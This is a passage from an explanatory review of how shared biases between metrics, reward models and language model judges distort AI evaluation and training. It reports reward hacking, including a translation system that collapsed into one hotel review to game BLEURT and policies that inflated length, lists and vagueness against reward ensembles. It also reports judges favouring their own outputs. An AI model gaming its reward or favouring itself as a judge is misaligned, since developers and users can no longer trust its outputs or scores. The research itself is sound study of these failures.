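2. Have it produce several candidate translations ŷ of each source sentence x (12 in this study).
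3. Score each candidate against the reference y with the metric, and convert the score to a risk Δ, which is low when the score is high.
4. Adjust the system's weights to lower the expected risk, Σ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y), then repeat with new candidates.

If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and metric scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the expected score is 0.69. Moving 0.1 of probability from the lowest-scoring candidate to the highest-scoring one raises it to 0.72. Unlike MBR decoding, minimum risk training changes the system, so mistakes that the metric scores too highly become more common in the next round of candidates.

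The table shows how much each metric's English-to-German score had changed when the metric used in training peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score dropped below zero.

| Trained against | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% | +10.9% |
| UniTE | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% | +19.1% |
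| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% | −423% |

The system trained against BLEURT had stopped translating. Its most common output, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, was a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT compares an output with the reference and never uses the source sentence. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

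Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the system's English–German training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suggest that BLEURT overrated the reviews for a related reason, since its developers had built much of its training data from translation corpora. If so, shared data and optimisation together produced the review. But nobody retrained either model without the reviews. Training against BLEURT also lowered scores on the other metrics for English to Finnish, where the training data came from European Union texts. The reviews in the data therefore explain why the system produced a hotel review better than why BLEURT so readily overrated bad translations.

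A newer experiment suggests why a single sentence took over. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies models trained with an automatic checker that wrongly accepts a particular output. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, rewarding that output on one prompt also makes it more likely on others. This effect grew as the checker accepted the output on more prompts, and it was exactly zero when each prompt had separate weights. Every training example reinforces a sentence that BLEURT accepts as a translation of anything in the same way.

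BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns it, failed differently. The German-to-English system trained to maximize it often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. Repetition is easy to predict, so a metric based on probability can overrate a system's repetitive output even if the two were trained on different texts.

Two changes prevented the BLEURT collapse. Yan and colleagues mixed the metric's objective with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the system for predicting each word of the human translation. When the two had about equal weight, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the neural metrics improved. They also trained the system on pairs of metrics. With BLEURT alone, the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, was 6.58 bits. Adding either COMET or BERTScore raised it to 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

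BERTScore's success is surprising, because it and BLEURT both use the language model BERT and their scores usually rise and fall together. But BERTScore matches individual words with the reference, so it gives a hotel review a low score whatever the base model. A second metric can evidently help even if it uses the same base model, as long as it lacks the flaw that training would exploit. Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward, which mixed BLEU with a neural metric and a judge, had similar protection. However, Yan and colleagues collected no human ratings, and they acknowledge that comparing metrics can't expose a flaw common to all of them.

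### Ensembles of reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a group of reward models is harder to exploit than one. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. On new examples from the same data, the 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. The largest models matched people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

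They disagreed much more once one of them chose the outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, much as in quality estimation decoding. These are the average scores of the chosen summaries when n was 64:

| Size of reward models | Scored by the model that chose | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
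|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The model that chose a summary scored it highest, as expected. But models with the same pretraining also scored it above the last column, by 53% to 73% as much. All the models had learned from the same human preferences, so this part of the excess came from the shared pretraining. This is some of the cleanest evidence that models built on the same base model share errors as a result.

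Averaging five reward models helped, and more so when their pretraining differed. The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen answer above an ordinary answer from the policy.

| Chosen by | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Chatbot replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

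Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point, and the differences could then be large. Using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues cut the weight of the penalty on this movement from 0.1 to 0.025. The larger model's score for the chatbot replies fell from 1.43 to −0.35 when a single reward model guided the training, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five that shared their pretraining, and from 1.51 to only 1.22 with five pretrained separately.

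Neither kind of ensemble removed the problem. In the chatbot preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, but after training against the more varied ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so averaging the scores couldn't help.

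The averaging formula predicts this limit, because adding more judges can't remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for training: if the models in an ensemble share a bias, the policy converges on the one that is optimal for their biased average. The five models in the experiment differed by seed, but they had the same architecture, drew their text from the same collection and learned from the same preferences. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an ensemble of unrelated models would do.

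### What a reward model keeps from its base

More recently, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models from different families in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using them to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the researchers had already noticed that two reward models from one developer gave different answers, although the developer had used the same preference data for both. The model based on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

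They extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing. Psychologists have lists of words for "agency" (success, skill) and "communion" (love, friends). The ten answers that a Gemma-based model scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The preferences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't simply giving familiar words high scores.

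The difference was there before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying chat models gave to each word, using

implicit reward = log P_Llama(y | x) − log P_Gemma(y | x)

The difference between the log probabilities Llama and Gemma assign to a word is, apart from a constant and a scale factor, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the formula for the best policy. This difference was weighted so that words neither model would ever say didn't count. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

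The ten public reward models differed in their training as well as their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 preferences to remove most of the difference. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion and still differed from both after that amount of data.

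These experiments are strong evidence that reward models inherit preferences, but weaker evidence that they misjudge quality, because there is no correct answer to whether love is greater than freedom. The experiments also measure only the reward models' scores, so they don't show how much a chatbot trained on those scores would change.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected whole answers to 977 prompts from eight chat models. They ranked the answers with reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI). The reward models built on each base ranked answers from that base model, or its close relatives, higher than the other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by preference data.

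Every group ranked the same replies, so a difference in the replies' quality can't explain the result. But the result doesn't show which group was wrong. If Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's replies higher than Llama-based ones do, the Qwen-based models may overrate those replies or the Llama-based models may underrate them. Reward models also inherit some real ability from their base models. In the same study, a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen identified the correct mathematical answer 71.6% of the time, slightly more often than one based on a Llama ten times its size (69.9%).

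A later measurement suggests that reward models' bias towards related models can be small. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Qwen-based model scored Qwen's responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based model did, while the Llama-based model showed no preference for Llama's responses. A bias this small would matter only when comparing systems that were already very close.

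### When kinship helps training

Malik and colleagues found that a related reward model, though it may be biased, is a safer choice for training than an unrelated one. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu that had so far learned only from example answers. They then measured the policy's average score on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions, which was 54.1 before this training. The reward models in the table were all trained with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. The best-of-16 scores come from a partly different set of tests, so they should be compared only with each other.

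| Reward model built on | Preference data | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct, another run | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, another run | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
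| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were more accurate and better at picking from 16 finished answers, but they were much worse as training targets, and one hardly improved the policy. A Tulu-based model with an accuracy of only 49.8 still brought the policy to 60.2. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using the leading model itself.

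"Lineage" here refers only to later training, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model. The experiment had to stay within one tokeniser, so it included no Qwen or Gemma reward models. It therefore shows that a shared pretrained base wasn't enough to make training work, but only three of the 17 reward models came from outside the Tulu line. Preference data also mattered, as the policy scored between 57.0 and 58.5 when trained with Tulu-based reward models that had learned only from the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from the policy's training prompts.

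These results are compatible with inherited bias because training and ranking use the scores differently. During reinforcement learning, all the answers to a prompt come from one policy, and the update depends on how each answer's score compares with that policy's usual score. A bonus for the reward model's own family therefore cancels, as BLEU's bias did among phrase-based systems, but it would fully affect a ranking of policies from different families.

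During training, a reward model has to tell one policy's better answers from its worse ones. A related model may do this well because it has learned from similar text. The spread of its scores could also matter. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward model's usefulness depends on how much its scores vary among a policy's answers, as well as on its accuracy. Best-of-16 sampling only needs the best answer to score highest, so it would work even if the scores differed very little. Reinforcement learning also gives the policy many more steps in which to exploit an error in the reward model. Malik and colleagues didn't test which of these explains their result.

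A preference for certain content doesn't cancel in this way. If a policy sometimes writes about freedom and sometimes about love, training it with a reward model that favours one topic will make it write about that topic more often, and mathematics tests won't detect the change. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues more generally that reward errors differ in how they affect training and that some do no harm. A reward model related to the policy can therefore improve measurable skills more than an unrelated one, while also strengthening preferences it shares with the policy.

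### A gold model in place of people

Measuring these effects properly takes many human ratings, so laboratories often simulate them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the usual design. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score on both the proxy and the gold model.

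The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the one in the policy formula.) The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and would be back at zero when d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the decline.

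But every model in the experiment, including the gold one, started from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. To see what this could hide, split the scores into quality q, a bias s common to both reward models, and separate errors:

proxy = q + s + e_proxy

gold = q + s + e_gold

Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score cancels s. Suppose training raises q by 1, s by 3 and e_proxy by 1. The proxy score rises by 5 and the gold score by 4, so the proxy seems to exaggerate the improvement only slightly, but people would see an improvement of only 1.

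A gold model with the same origin can therefore hide shared bias. Giving it a different base would only partly solve this, because the proxies learn from its labels and would pick up its biases whatever their own base. Gao and colleagues recognise both difficulties. They warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated, and that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their curves are good evidence of how a policy exploits the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but they probably understate the gap between a proxy and what people want.

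Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can miss cases in which further training makes the policy worse. They found more such cases when they compared the answers using PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, than when they used a larger T5 model that was. They also note that an earlier check by Bai and colleagues may have understated the problem, because its reward models had separate preference data but the same pretraining.

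*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a measurable decline under a "stronger evaluation signal". A gold model that shares the proxy's biases isn't stronger in this sense just because it is larger. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* takes more care, reporting its main results separately under the Llama-based gold model, the Qwen-based one and a language model judge. The conclusions pointed the same way each time. The two gold models' scores had a correlation of 0.925, so they generally agree, but the correlation doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes.

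### The comparison nobody has published

The evidence on reward models lacks a counterpart to the Systran comparison, in which people rated two translation systems that BLEU had scored almost equally. The most direct counterpart would start with the human ratings. Researchers would take policies from different lineages, such as Llama and Qwen, have people rate their answers blind, and keep policies with equal ratings. They would then score the answers with one reward model. If it was built on Llama and scored the Llama policy higher, the advantage would be undeserved, because people had rated the policies equally.

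That result alone wouldn't prove that the shared model family was the cause, because the Llama policy's answers might be longer. As with metrics, rebuilding the reward model on Qwen with the same preference data would help separate the two explanations. If each reward model scores the policy from its own family higher, length can't explain both results. If both score the Qwen policy higher, they probably share a preference that has little to do with family.

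As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on reward models. Malik and colleagues used the crossed design but didn't control for quality, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared reward models with each other, not with human ratings.

Experiments with language model judges come closer, but their results are mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested four families of open models, with no judge scoring its own output. Judges scored members of their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 points higher than other judges did. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family bias in Llama or Mistral judges when they held human ratings constant. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on their own outputs and found that eight favoured them and nine marked them down. These results don't establish even the direction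 of the effect in a reward model, which has had further training on preferences.

This question would matter most when a reward model compares answers from several model families, as when developers use one to filter training data written by a mixture of models. A family bonus cancels out when training a single policy, but in this case it would affect which models' answers the next model learns from.

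## Tests of new metrics, held-out metrics and judge panels

Human ratings cost too much to collect for every experiment, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce shared bias while keeping evaluation automatic. They first tried to correct BLEU's bias towards outputs that match the reference's wording.

### Matching sentence structure

In May 2007 the manager of GALE, DARPA's translation programme, called a meeting about BLEU's low scores for rule-based systems. The researchers there asked whether a metric could recognise a correct translation whose structure differed from the reference's. Hovy reports that Liz Boschee of the research company BBN then adapted software built to find redundant and irrelevant passages in search results. The software turns the output and the reference into trees that show how the parts of each sentence fit together, then measures how well one tree matches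 the other. It accepts certain changes of structure and some simple paraphrases, so in principle it could match a passive clause to an active one.

The test used 4,762 sentences from one translation system. Editors had already corrected them for HTER, which counts the changes a translation needs. A sentence that matches its reference well should need few changes, so a good matching score should have a strong negative correlation with HTER. TER counts edits against the ordinary reference, so its correlation should be positive.

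| Measure | Correlation with HTER |
|---|---|
| Match of the whole tree | −0.29 |
| Match of subtrees | −0.47 |
| Match of single nodes | −0.54 |
| Average of the three | −0.50 |
| TER | 0.53 |

The best version was hardly better than the existing metric TER. It was also the version that used the least structure, and the correlation weakened as the match included larger parts of the tree. Comparing against HTER may have helped TER, because the two count edits in much the same way and differ mainly in that HTER uses a corrected translation as the reference. Hovy listed checking statistical significance as a next step.

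The test also couldn't show whether tree matching was fairer to rule-based systems, which was the question behind the project. That would have required output from both kinds of system. The test used output from a single system, so it could show only how well each score tracked differences between sentences.

### Rewording the references

*BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) kept the existing metrics and changed the references. Human translators often follow the structure of the source text more closely than someone writing freely in the target language would. References in this style, known as translationese, share more word sequences with a literal output than with a freer one of the same quality. Hovy had suggested a similar reason why BLEU gave rule-based systems low scores.

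Freitag, Grangier and Caswell asked linguists to paraphrase existing reference translations. If a reference reads "The committee approved the budget on Monday", a paraphrase might be "On Monday, the spending plan got the committee's backing". A literal translation can no longer match the reference as easily by keeping the source's word order, so its matches depend more on whether it has the right content.

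With the paraphrased references, metric scores for the WMT19 English-to-German systems correlated better with human ratings. The correlation also improved for metrics that compare neural representations of words and for systems trained partly on machine-translated text, whose rankings under standard references had matched human ratings poorly. Giving BLEU several references at once, an older remedy, did not improve its correlation for high-quality output.

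Paraphrasing references requires skilled writers for every new test set, and it can't help quality estimation metrics or judges that use no reference. It also offers little protection against optimisation against the metric. BLEURT gave one German hotel review a high score whatever the reference was, so rewording the reference would probably not have lowered the score much.

### What neural metrics changed

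Neural metrics reduced the same bias without new references, because they can credit synonyms and changes of word order. In the 2021 experiment by Freitag and colleagues, people preferred the translations selected with BLEURT, even though those translations had lower BLEU scores.

But most neural metrics use similar network designs and learn from similar data, as Pombal and colleagues point out, so an error in one is likely to appear in others. BLEU and chrF don't share a base model with any translation system, but they can underrate a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. A disagreement between either of them and a neural metric therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

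### Scoring with a different metric

Researchers who optimise a system against one metric often report results on another, which is called a held-out metric. Pombal and colleagues examined whether this works. They describe an ordinary evaluation as

estimated quality = M(x, h(x), r)

where M is the metric, x the source text, h(x) the system's output and r the reference. Under metric interference, this becomes

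estimated quality = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

where M′ is a metric that influenced the output. M′ can be M itself or a metric with some of the same errors. Interference is direct when M′ picks among finished translations, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when M′ affects the system's weights, for example by selecting its training data or guiding its tuning.

A held-out metric is a fair check only if it agrees with M′ for no other reason than that both recognise good translations. Pombal and colleagues tested this for indirect interference by training Google's small Gemma 2B model on four sets of 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. They drew one set at random and let a different quality estimation metric choose each of the others. The sets had little overlap. These are the English-to-Chinese results, where lower is better for MetricX:

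| Training data chosen by | chrF | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.4 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | 26.6 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET | 26.1 | 59.1 | 68.5 | 75.3 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 2.66 |

CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX each gave the highest score to the system trained on data selected with that metric. The versions of XCOMET and MetricX used to select the data don't use references, but the versions used for the scores in the table do, so the advantage carried over to a closely related version of each metric.

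By most metrics, filtered data was better than random data, and filtering with CometKiwi improved every score in all the language pairs tested. Filtering probably made the translations better. The scores are much less useful for choosing between the filters, because each filter scores best on the metric it uses, and Pombal and colleagues had no human ratings of these systems.

Direct interference had stronger effects. In the team's Tower experiment, using COMET for MBR decoding changed the English-to-Chinese scores as follows:

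| Scored with | Greedy decoding | Chosen by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| XCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |

A developer would have seen an improvement with XCOMET, CometKiwi or MetricX as the held-out metric, but a decline with BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. Since people didn't rate these translations, it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which group of metrics was right.

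For individual sentences where chrF did not change, choosing by COMET still raised the COMET score by almost two points on average. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, when two systems differ by that much in ordinary comparisons, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. That relationship does not hold for optimised output, so the 95% figure does not apply here.

Selecting translations by BLEURT score also inflated their COMET scores, though less. The two metrics' scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75, which comes partly from shared errors and partly from real quality. When a system's drafts vary, the one with the highest BLEURT score also tends to be one that COMET overrates. The same pattern appeared when outputs were selected with one of the language model judges Prometheus 2 and InstructScore and scored with the other.

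### Estimating the score without the interference

Pombal and colleagues then tried to correct the inflated scores with a method they call MintAdjust. It needs no human ratings. In their main test, it worked like this:

1. Take translations that no metric helped to choose, such as Tower's output with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET, the metric to be corrected, and with four others (chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX).
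3. Train a random forest to predict the COMET score from the other four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts translations into groups by their scores.
4. Score the translations that COMET helped to choose with the same four metrics.
5. Use the forest's prediction in place of the actual COMET score, and do the same for the rival systems.

Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores usually have a COMET score of about 87. If a translation chosen with the help of COMET has the same combination but a COMET score of 90, MintAdjust replaces the 90 with about 87 and attributes the other three points to interference.

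The test used 11 language pairs from WMT24, where Tower had used COMET for MBR decoding and people had rated the results. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked Tower against its rivals with soft pairwise accuracy. For a pair of systems, this is

accuracy = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Each p comes from a statistical test of whether the first system is better. It is close to 0 if the scores clearly favour one system and close to 1 if they clearly favour the other. If the human ratings give 0.05 and the metric gives 0.15, the metric gets 0.90 for that pair. If the metric gives 0.95, it clearly favours the wrong system and gets only 0.10. In the table, "strong rivals" are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

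| Metric | Tower against all rivals | Tower against strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET, corrected by MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made no practical difference over all rivals. Among strong rivals, it raised accuracy by 0.0071 across at most 32 comparisons, so the total gain is about a quarter of what would come from turning one completely wrong comparison into a completely right one. MintAdjust was somewhat more consistent across languages, with an average rank of 1.5 among the methods tested on strong rivals, against 2.2 for uncorrected COMET.

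The held-out metrics were no more accurate than uncorrected COMET, the metric that had guided Tower. XCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX were all slightly less accurate, and so was AutoRank, which here combines those three with chrF, the other held-out metric.

XCOMET and AutoRank have identical scores in both columns, probably because they rank Tower above nearly every rival with high confidence. This was usually correct, because Tower was a strong system. Comparing Tower with all rivals is therefore a poor test of whether a metric overrates it, since a metric that did so would still get most pairs right.

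Pombal and colleagues also tested MintAdjust with 18 combinations of input metrics and training systems. The best combination used only reference-based metrics, learned from every other available system, and reached 0.8656 over all rivals. That is a larger improvement, but they found it by comparing variants on the same test data. A simple sentence-level average of the same metrics, with no correction, reached 0.8457, so about half of the gain came from choosing better inputs.

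MintAdjust also can't remove an error that all its input metrics share. In the example of the Chinese seller, MetricX and XCOMET both gave their best scores to a translation with an invented stock shortage. A forest that relied on those two scores would predict a high COMET score. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the input scores are biased too, and hope that using many metrics will dilute the bias.

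### Panels of judges

Kovacs and colleagues found that choosing translations with an ensemble of metrics helped. A panel applies the same idea to language model judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. The panel decided by majority vote whether an answer to a factual question was correct, and averaged its members' scores for chatbot replies.

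The first three columns below show agreement with human annotators on three collections of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column shows the correlation with a ranking based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
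| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every measure and cost about one-eighth to one-seventh as much. GPT-4 did worse partly because of its instructions. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's advantage over its best member was much smaller, at 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

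Panels can also reduce self-preference. In one of the tests, each judge that was also a contestant scored itself more generously, relative to human annotators, than any other judge scored it. A panel dilutes this error because only one member favors each contestant in this way. Across contestants, the panel's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. The researchers all worked at Cohere, which makes Command R, one of the three panel members.

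Mixing judges from different model families reduces the bonus that judges give their own family but doesn't remove it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that answers from four families of open models received on average 6.7 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. A panel with one judge from each family would still give each of those families a bonus of about 1.7 points, and would give none to a model from outside them. Changing the make-up of a panel balanced by family altered 18.5% of the pairwise results.

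Awuni and colleagues showed the judges every pair in both orders, and the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. Counting those cases as ties removes the effect of order, but it also discards any real preference the judges had.

### Errors that the whole panel shares

Kohli's nine judges made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli also measured how this affected accuracy on four tasks. In three, the judges were asked about the relationship between short statements, with 100 people's answers to each question as the standard. In the fourth, RewardBench, they were asked which of two chatbot replies was better. The last column shows the estimated accuracy of the same judges if their errors had been independent.

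| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all four tasks, but Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best. A developer without those answers might pick a poor judge, and a panel protects against that.

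On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

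Kohli tried combining the votes by weighting judges by their accuracy and by using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.9 independent judges, less than the full panel of nine. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly reports that judges from different families still made correlated errors when they shared a prompt. Single-family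 juries did even worse, with correlations above 0.94 for Qwen3 on one test.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 models. Measured by right and wrong answers, they were still worth only about two independent votes. Li and colleagues also asked how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one answer, 30% another and 10% a third, a good panel should divide its votes in roughly the same proportions. They compared the panel's error with that of a small group of people drawn at random:

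equivalent number of people = J / E

E is the panel's average squared error, and J is the expected squared error of one person's answer. A group of m people has an expected squared error of J/m, so a panel is worth J/E people. For example, a panel with a quarter of one person's error is worth four people. The 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of judges of the same kind would be worth between 2.4 and 4.0.

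Choosing panel members more carefully helped a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy. The judges they removed were all in the top six, yet the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Several of the best judges made the same mistakes, so a weaker judge that made different ones helped the panel more. However, finding the right replacements required human labels.

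A more diverse panel isn't necessarily more accurate either. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which a panel's errors became 14% more diverse, by a standard measure, while its squared error rose by 25%. That measure counts how many different directions the errors take but doesn't account for whether they cancel when averaged.

Agreement within a panel can't reveal errors that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible example. Each model filled in a questionnaire about its own behaviour, and then 151 people and a panel of three language models rated samples of that behaviour. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings.

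None of the three judges had rated models from its own company, so ordinary self-preference doesn't explain this. Language models may have a common idea of what a helpful assistant is like that people only partly share. The evidence is weak, because the difference was significant in only one test (p = 0.04), which Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons, and there were only 25 models.

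### Reducing self-preference in one judge

A developer with only one good judge can instead change how that judge scores answers. The simplest step is to remove authorship labels, which shifted scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, though an answer's wording may still reveal its author.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tests a different way of asking for a verdict. The baseline is how often a judge picks its own answer over another of equal quality. To find such pairs, the study had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10 and kept pairs whose average scores were within 0.25 points. It then computed

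bias = rate of choosing own answer − rate of choosing another model's designated answer

The second rate comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. An answer counts as chosen only if the judge picks it in both presentation orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time, a bias of 30.7 percentage points.

Under the new procedure, the judge picks the better answer on each of five qualities (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the majority decides. The idea is that a familiar style will influence five specific judgments less than one general one. For four judges with high self-preference, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges' bias must have fallen by less than 20% on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes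 increased the bias.

These figures depend on the two models that judged which answers were equally good. In a check on difficult cases, their judgments matched human groupings of similar answers 79.8% of the time. If the two models underrated a strength of LongCat's answers, some of LongCat's measured self-preference was deserved, and the new procedure may have removed some of that deserved preference along with the bias.

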